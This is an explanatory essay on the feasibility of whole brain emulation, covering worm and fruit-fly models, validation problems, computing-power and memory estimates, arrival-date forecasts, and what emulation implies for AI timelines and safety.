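Sandberg suggests that a series of machines and programs might convert a brain into software mechanically, without anyone needing to understand how the brain works. He compares this to someone who knows nothing about carpentry building a piece of furniture by following sufficiently detailed IKEA instructions. He also compares it to a compiler, a program that turns human-readable code into machine code by applying rules of syntax, regardless of what the software is for.

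Both comparisons show that the person doing the copying doesn't need to understand the system, but somebody still has to supply the rules. IKEA's designers know how the parts fit together, and the people who write compilers have exact definitions of both languages. The equivalent for a brain would be a rule for working out a synapse's strength and timing from its image, and nobody has a complete one. Sandberg accepts that building the system might take a sophisticated understanding of how the components work. Under non-organicism, the builders therefore don't need a theory of the mind, but they still need an enormous amount of cell biology.

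Builders can learn how neurons behave by recording them in a living animal, but nobody has recorded 90% of the neurons in any animal at once. The best recordings cover about half of a worm's neurons, about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and around 1% of a mouse's neurons. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can pick out single cells only to a depth of about 1.5 millimetres. For mammals, Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that builders will have to infer how neurons behave from their structure and molecules. They suggest learning how to do this in small animals, where researchers can both record the neurons and map their structure and molecules.

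### Why the worm has not been enough

Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986. The worm has only about 300 neurons, yet nobody has produced a faithful emulation of it, and critics of WBE often point this out.

One reason is that the diagram's makers pieced it together by hand from several worms over about 15 years. Later maps show that 40–50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. A bigger problem is that the diagram shows which neurons connect but not what the connections do. OpenWorm, a collaborative project begun in 2011, had electrical recordings for only a few of the worm's ion channels and had to estimate the others from related channels in other species.

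The worm is also hard to record. Schons notes that its head swings by nearly twice its own width every second as it crawls, and that no current algorithm can follow all the shapes its body makes. Researchers could not switch on chosen worm neurons with light until 2005, almost twenty years after the diagram appeared.

Randi and colleagues (2023) measured the signals directly by activating neurons one at a time and watching how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The wiring diagram was a poor guide to the signals, which often took different routes because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, which are small signalling molecules of this kind, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation that included them.

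Recordings alone have not solved the problem either. Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on the activity of 284 worms, without modelling the biology, and could predict activity about 20 seconds ahead. Predicting nine times as far ahead would require recordings from around 8,400 worms.

The most complete worm model so far is BAAIWorm (2024), which places a detailed simulation of 136 neurons in a simulated body. It reproduces one behaviour, the worm's zigzag path towards an attractive chemical, which is far short of the full range that criterion 2 requires. Its builders checked only five of the neuron models against electrical recordings, and chose synapse strengths that made the network's activity match real data.

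This history is evidence against the idea that producing the wiring diagram is most of the work of emulating a brain. It doesn't refute non-organicism, because nobody has yet measured the worm's parts well enough to test it.

### The fly

The fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons, and its wiring has proved more informative. Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) modelled 64 types of cell in its visual system, using the connectome and knowledge of the task the circuit performs. The model predicted activity across the fly's motion-detecting pathway. But knowing a circuit's task is the kind of high-level understanding that Sandberg hopes to do without.

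Also in 2024, Shiu and colleagues published a model of the whole fly brain, with roughly 50 million synaptic connections. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, which leak away over time, and fires when the total passes a threshold. Whether a neuron's synapses excite or inhibit depends on its neurotransmitter, which software had estimated. When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the activity spread through the network to the neurons that control feeding, much as it does in real flies. The model also reproduced the circuit for grooming the antennae.

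Eon Systems, the San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, claims that the model predicts motor behaviour with 95% accuracy, in promotional text carried by Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*. The published successes, however, concern feeding and grooming, and Schons points out that most of the simulated brain was silent during the feeding test. The model also lacks learning, hormones, internal states such as hunger, and the detailed shapes of neurons. It is still the best evidence so far that a model with very simple neurons can predict some of a brain's functions from its wiring.

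In March 2026 Eon connected this model to a simulated body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* reported the company's claim. In Eon's video the fly walks towards food, stops to groom off virtual dust, and eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a much more modest account. The brain model controls the body through a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands out of a fly's brain, and the team chose by hand how strongly each one affects movement. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The company calls the simulated visual system "decorative" because it has so little effect on behaviour.

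Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, showed that lifelike walking proves little about the accuracy of the brain model behind it. They connected a simulation of the worm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly body. They connected the body's sensors at random to the worm's sensory neurons, and trained a neural network to convert the output of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The simulated body walked like a fly. All the learning took place in the trained network, and the researchers say that random wiring in place of the worm's would have worked just as well.

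This result undermines Eon's video more than it undermines the brain model, which Shiu and colleagues had tested against particular neurons in real flies. Benjamin Cowley, a neuroscientist interviewed in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, suggests scrambling the connectome to see whether the behaviour survives, which would be a useful control. Eon's fly clearly fails criterion 2, since it has only a few behaviours and cannot learn. It shows at most part of the spontaneous, species-typical activity that criterion 1 requires. Shiu told the magazine that it is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he would prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

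Better data may improve how models connect the brain to the body. A map of the fly's entire nervous system, which *Nature* published in June 2026, traces how the nervous system interacts with the rest of the body. Earlier maps left out these interactions, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*.

### Data or hardware

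Much of this evidence comes from combining measurements of different animals. A project at Harvard, Google Research and the Janelia research campus has instead recorded about 70,000 neurons in one zebrafish larva while it behaved, then scanned its brain. Proofreading is the slowest part, and Schons expected the finished connectome in 2026. Researchers should then be able to test directly how much knowing the wiring improves predictions of activity. The work has cost more than $10 million since 2019, for an animal with about 100,000 neurons.

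*State of Brain Emulation 2025* concludes that better models mainly require "more and higher quality experimental data", rather than better hardware or algorithms. Its authors want funders to pay for that data, which could bias their conclusion, but the evidence from worm modelling supports it. Schons estimates that a single computer chip from the 1980s could have run about 2,000 simple model neurons, several times as many as the worm has, so a lack of computing power did not hold back a simple worm model.

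In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom expected a more even spread of difficulties. Fight Aging!'s *A Preliminary Roadmap to Whole Brain Emulation* quotes a passage in which they ask for "relatively modest" gains in microscope resolution, harder work on automating the scan, and a research push on inferring what neurons do. They thought ordinary progress would produce the neural models and the hardware. They were right about resolution and automation, but inferring function, one item on their list, has become the central problem. In 2013 Sandberg still described computing power as "the real feasibility question" for running the model.

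### Checking the copy

Even with enough data, the builders would have to show that their model was right. WBE requires structural validity, meaning that the model works the way the brain does. But if the brain has been destroyed, the builders can check only whether the model matches old data, which is called replicative validity. Sandberg concedes that establishing structural validity will probably require new testing methods. He imagines giving the team that copied the 6502 chip another chip whose purpose they did not know. They would probably reconstruct it, but would struggle to tell whether they had done so correctly.

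The gap is serious because quite different models can match the same data. The Blue Brain Project built a detailed model of 4.2 million neurons in the rat cortex, and its activity resembled that of living animals in several experiments. Its builders had no map of the real connections, so they placed synapses where simulated branches came close together, then removed some until the density looked right. Zanichelli and colleagues note that other combinations of settings could have produced similar activity, so the match does not show that the model works as a rat's brain does.

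Stricter tests are possible in animals. Experimenters can record a brain before scanning it and withhold some of the recordings from the people who build the model, so that nobody can tune the model to fit them. Under Sandberg's definitions this still tests only replicative validity, because the data already exist. Zanichelli and colleagues also want tests that interfere with the brain. If silencing a group of neurons changes an animal's behaviour, silencing their counterparts in the model should change the model's behaviour in the same way. This comes closer to testing structural validity, because a model that produces the right output through the wrong mechanism will probably respond differently.

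In species whose individuals are much alike, experimenters can also test the model's predictions on other members. That helps with criterion 2 but not with criterion 3, which concerns one particular brain. Single-cell recordings in people come only from small areas, during medical treatment, so there would be few detailed records to check a human emulation against. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals, and so to be generic rather than copies of anyone.

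### Trial emulations that might suffer

This testing raises an ethical problem. Sandberg writes that the research will "most certainly" involve subjecting software that might have experiences to unpleasant conditions. An early human emulation might have missing senses or badly set synapses, and its builders would have to run it to find the faults. No test can show whether an emulation has experiences (criterion 5), so the builders could not be sure whether a failed trial had hurt anyone. The tests that best reveal a model's inner workings also require deliberately disrupting it many times.

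Sandberg concludes that the necessary experiments might be technically possible but wrong to perform, because the risk of suffering is too great. He considers this a possible obstacle to WBE, but doubts it would stop people from exploiting the technology if the rewards were high enough.

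## Computing power, arrival dates and what they imply for AI timelines

Even with a complete scan and a good model, the builders would need a computer that could run the model. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate the processing power required by multiplying the number of parts in the model by the number of operations it takes to update one part and the number of updates each part needs per second. They then forecast when a $1 million machine will be able to emulate a human brain in real time.

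For level 5 (electrophysiology), they assume 10¹⁵ compartments, or about 10,000 for each neuron. Each compartment takes 10³ operations per update and needs 10⁴ updates per second, so the total is 10¹⁵ × 10³ × 10⁴ = 10²² FLOPS. Their estimates for this and three other levels are:

| Level | Processing (FLOPS) | Memory (terabytes) | Fast enough for $1 million, supercomputer trend | Fast enough for $1 million, commodity trend |
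|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5, electrophysiology | 10²² | 10,000 | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6, metabolome | 10²⁵ | 10⁶ | 2044 | 2087 |
| 10, single molecules | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 2111 | 2201 |

Under the assumed supercomputer trend, a dollar buys ten times as much processing every 3.7 years, compared with every 6.4 years under the assumed commodity trend, for ordinary computers.

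The arithmetic is inconsistent in places. The factors for level 4 are 10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations and 10³ updates, which multiply to 10¹⁹ rather than 10¹⁸. At level 5 the table gives the 10³ operations as a figure per millisecond, which would make the total 10²¹. Sandberg and Bostrom call the figures order-of-magnitude estimates, and point out that a tenfold error moves a forecast by only about five years. The choice of level matters much more, since moving from level 4 to level 6 multiplies the processing by ten million and delays the forecast by 25 years on one trend and 45 on the other.

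### Checking the price forecasts

Prices since 2008 show that the supercomputer forecast for level 4 was far too optimistic. Zanichelli and colleagues put El Capitan, one of the world's fastest supercomputers, at 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOPS, and the typical cost of a leading supercomputer at $600 million. At that price, 10¹⁸ FLOPS costs about $345 million, whereas the forecast was $1 million by 2019.

The commodity trend has held up well. It implied that a $1 billion project could afford 10¹⁸ FLOPS in 2023, and El Capitan reached that speed in 2024. If prices keep falling at the commodity rate, a $1 million machine will be fast enough for level 4 in about 2040, close to the forecast of 2042.

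Rental prices also show how far away the $1 million machine is. In 2026 an Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, rents for about $2 an hour. It performs about 67 trillion operations a second on the kind of arithmetic that brain models use, so 10¹⁸ FLOPS takes about 15,000 chips. Renting that many costs about $30,000 an hour, so $1 million pays for about 33 hours.

Level 5 is much further off. It would take about 5,700 machines like El Capitan, at a cost of more than $3 trillion. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 is enough, human emulation "should be possible before mid-century". On the commodity trend, a $1 billion project would reach level 5 in 2049 and a $1 million machine in 2068, so their conclusion could still barely come true, but only for a very expensive project.

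A simpler model of each neuron would make emulation possible much sooner. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a cluster like xAI's Colossus, which had 100,000 H100 chips when they described it, could run a human brain modeled with five compartments per neuron instead of 10,000. But this model leaves out neuromodulators, glia and long-term changes in synapses, so the emulation could not form new memories.

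### Memory and data movement

Sandberg and Bostrom thought that processing was more likely than memory to limit emulation. They forecast that $1 million would buy enough memory for levels 4 and 5 by 2019. Since then, processing has improved much faster than memory. Zanichelli and colleagues find that processing power grew about 42,400-fold between the Earth Simulator, a leading Japanese machine of 2004, and El Capitan, while memory grew only 540-fold. El Capitan has more than enough processing power for the printed level 4 estimate, but its 5,400 terabytes of fast memory are only two-thirds of what level 4 requires.

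Memory is also a constraint for smaller brains. A single recent AI chip can do the calculations for a fairly simple model of a mouse brain, but the model takes up one to two terabytes and the chip holds at most 0.288 terabytes.

Moving data is a further constraint. Most simulations update every neuron and synapse about 10,000 times a second, and chips that share the work have to keep exchanging results. An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it, which could reduce the computing by a couple of orders of magnitude. The savings shrink when many neurons fire at once, and detailed neuron models are hard to run this way because their voltages change continuously.

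A simulation of the whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, shows what current machines can do. The model has almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 brain regions, according to the Allen Institute, a research organisation that helped to build it (Dueweke, 2025). Anton Arkhipov, one of the project's leaders, told GeekWire that each neuron had hundreds of compartments and that the simulation ran 32 times slower than a living brain.

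That is slower than the Roadmap's formula suggests. Even with 1,000 compartments per neuron, the level 5 calculation gives about 10¹⁷ FLOPS for ten million neurons. Fugaku's rated speed is more than four times that, so the simulation ran at least 140 times slower than the formula predicts. Time spent moving data probably explains part of the gap, though the computation needed for each compartment may also differ from the Roadmap's figure. If other machines have similar shortfalls, the prices above are too low.

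Arkhipov thinks a simulation of a whole macaque brain, with six billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku. But he told GeekWire that a model can run successfully and still be incomplete or wrong. The mouse model has no plasticity, no neuromodulators and only a rough version of the senses, and he says improving it would take much more data.

Simpler models have already reached roughly human size. RIKEN, the Japanese research institute that operates Fugaku, reports a simulation of 45 billion neurons and 35 trillion synapses. A 2024 project ran another human-scale model on 14,000 graphics chips, taking up to about two minutes to simulate one second. Neither project had a map of a real person's synapses, so neither could come close to meeting criterion 3, a copy of one particular brain.

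### Sandberg's forecast

Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) simulates 100,000 possible futures. In each one, WBE arrives once computing power, scanning, and the neuroscience needed to turn a scan into a working model are all ready.

For computing power, the program picks a level of detail around level 5, a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a curve for how fast computing gets cheaper. Serious work on scanning begins at a random time in the 30 years after 2014 and takes about a decade. The neuroscience begins at the same time, but its duration varies much more, with a standard deviation of 30 years. Sandberg chose these ranges himself and says readers should take the predictions with "a great deal of salt".

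In the model's futures where WBE arrives, the median date is 2064. Half of the dates fall between 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4% fall before 2040. In 20% of all futures the hardware never becomes good enough, and counting those would push the median later. The model assumes that emulation is possible in principle, so it cannot support the case for feasibility.

The result is sensitive to what Sandberg assumes about computing prices:

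| Price assumption | Median arrival | Middle half of dates | Hardware never good enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main data, progress levels off | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 20% |
| Older data, progress levels off | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 51% |
| Plain exponential, no levelling off | 2115 | 2101–2129 | None |

Robin Hanson objected to the levelling off in an earlier version of the model, which used the older data and gave the median of 2059. In that version, the cost of computing approached a permanent floor by about 2040. Hanson accepted that progress might slow, but found it very implausible that it would soon stop for good while artificial computing was still far more expensive than biological brains. He also objected that the money available for a project never grew, as if the economy had stopped growing too.

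The exponential version removes the floor, but it puts WBE about 50 years later because a single exponential follows the slow long-term trend and misses the faster progress after 2000. Hanson's objection therefore undermines the scenarios in which WBE never arrives, but it doesn't show that WBE will arrive sooner.

Neuroscientists expect a longer wait. In the 2025 survey *What are memories made of?*, the median respondent gave a 10% chance of a human emulation by 2075, 50% by 2125 and 90% by 2200. The 50% dates were 2065 for a mouse and 2045 for the worm. These views may not be typical, because the response rate was only 7% in the larger group contacted and 12% in the smaller one. Respondents also had to choose from a list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125.

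People who build brain models tend to be more optimistic. The Allen Institute wrote in May 2026 that human emulation was probably "a few decades away", and that complete fly and zebrafish emulations could take three to eight years. In *Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations*, Igarashi extrapolates from trends in computing and neuroscience to project cell-level simulations of a whole mouse brain around 2034, a marmoset brain around 2044 and a human brain later. Unlike emulations, these simulations would not have to reproduce a particular animal.

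### Warning and the number of copies

In Sandberg's model, hardware is the last technology to arrive in 56% of the futures where emulation succeeds. In those futures, people would get plenty of warning, because emulations of smaller animals would already work while human ones were still too expensive. The first human emulation would use most of the computing power the project could afford, so there would be few copies.

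Neuroscience comes last in 35% of futures. A breakthrough could then arrive suddenly after years of little apparent progress, when computers are already cheap. In some of these futures, $1 million is enough to run billions of emulations at once, though Sandberg doubts how seriously to take the extremes. Scanning comes last in 8% of futures, and most emulations might then be copies of the few people whose brains had been scanned.

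Evidence since 2014 is mixed on whether neuroscience or hardware will come last. A lack of data on how neurons behave is the main obstacle to better models today, which makes a late breakthrough in neuroscience more likely. But if emulation requires the full 10²² FLOPS of level 5, hardware could still come last. The number of compartments each neuron needs therefore affects both the computing power required and how much warning people would get.

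### What feasibility implies for AI

If WBE works, an emulation that met criterion 4 could do a normal human job, so human-level AI would arrive no later than the first such emulation. It could arrive earlier, because engineers may build it without copying a brain. The latest date also depends on someone completing an emulation, which the feasibility of WBE does not guarantee.

Researchers have also used estimates of the brain's computing power as benchmarks for AI. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared the retina with computer vision programs, scaled up the result, and concluded that a computer could match the brain with about 10¹⁴ instructions a second. In 2020 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOPS would be enough to match the brain's performance at its tasks, given the right software. The Roadmap's figure for level 5 is ten million times higher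 because it is an estimate of what it would take to copy the brain's workings as well as match its performance.

These yardsticks are now mainly of historical interest. A single H100 can already perform about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, according to Zanichelli and colleagues' figures for Colossus. That much processing on one chip did not produce human-level AI, which also depends on software and training. Forecasters can now measure what AI systems do instead of comparing their hardware with a brain.

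This weakens one of the Roadmap's arguments for studying WBE. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that WBE seemed to have a well-defined goal, whereas AI had no "clear metric of how far we are from success". WBE does have the clearer goal, at least for criteria 1 to 4. But although researchers can count the neurons they have mapped, they can't tell what fraction of the whole task that represents without knowing how much detail is enough. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates of the processing power needed range from 10¹⁵ FLOPS at level 3 to 10⁴³ at level 10.

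AI has since gained a useful measure of progress, though it has no agreed endpoint either. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how many hours the task takes a skilled human. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its tasks, most of which involve software. It was about one hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. No measure of brain emulation is improving at anything near this pace, so AI will very probably reach human level first unless something stops its development.

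### Whether emulation would still matter

Some people who worry about AI hope emulation could be a safer route. A copy of a trustworthy person would start out with human values, whereas engineers have to train an AI to behave well and may fail. A group of such copies might help manage the arrival of more powerful AI.

This plan needs a very accurate copy. Drugs and lack of sleep can change someone's judgement or mood, and small errors in an emulation's learning rules might do the same. The copy would also live in circumstances that no human has experienced, so the original person's good character would be weaker evidence of how it would behave.

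Sceptics also argue that emulations would come too late and cost too much. According to one 2026 estimate, which assumes several ways of saving computing power, a human emulation running in real time would need about 20,000 H100 chips, mostly to provide enough memory. That would cost about $40,000 an hour, compared with perhaps $200 for a highly paid professional. The emulation might run up to five times faster than a person, but it would still cost far more for the same work. The same chips could run more than a thousand copies of a leading AI model. Chip prices will fall, but that will make AI cheaper as well as emulations.

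This is a strong argument against using emulations as ordinary workers. It matters less to someone who wants to survive as an emulation, or to a neuroscientist who wants to experiment on one. Emulations might also affect the transition to advanced AI if governments agreed to halt AI development for long enough to build them.

Another objection is that the research could make AI more dangerous before it produced an emulation. Researchers would first have to work out how parts of the brain learn, and AI companies could use those discoveries long before anyone had emulated a whole human brain. Filling gaps in the data with machine learning would make this worse, because the model might become more capable without becoming more like a person.

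How much emulation research would speed up AI depends on how much AI still has to learn from the brain. Most of the advances behind today's systems came from engineering and mathematics, and one rough estimate is that $100 million of emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. A counterargument is that neuroscience has contributed little because it has not yet discovered the brain's main learning rules, so its past contribution is a poor guide to its future one. But AI is already advancing quickly without those rules, which leaves less time for their discovery to make a difference.

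AI is more likely to speed up emulation than emulation is to speed up AI. AI already traces neurons and corrects the maps, and it could design experiments and write better simulation software. Sandberg's model leaves this out, and the neuroscientists surveyed in 2024 were not asked to assume advanced AI. If AI takes over much of the research, the estimates of 2064 and 2125 could both be far too late.

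Some of the work would still take time, since technicians have to preserve, slice, stain and image the tissue, and lab-grown neurons take one to three months to mature before anyone can test them. Because scanning destroys the brain, the builders would want to succeed with mice before trying a person. One optimistic estimate is that the first human emulation would take around six months even with superhuman AI and about $10 billion, and more than a year is more likely. An emulation built this way would come after human-level AI, so its date could not help predict when that AI would arrive.
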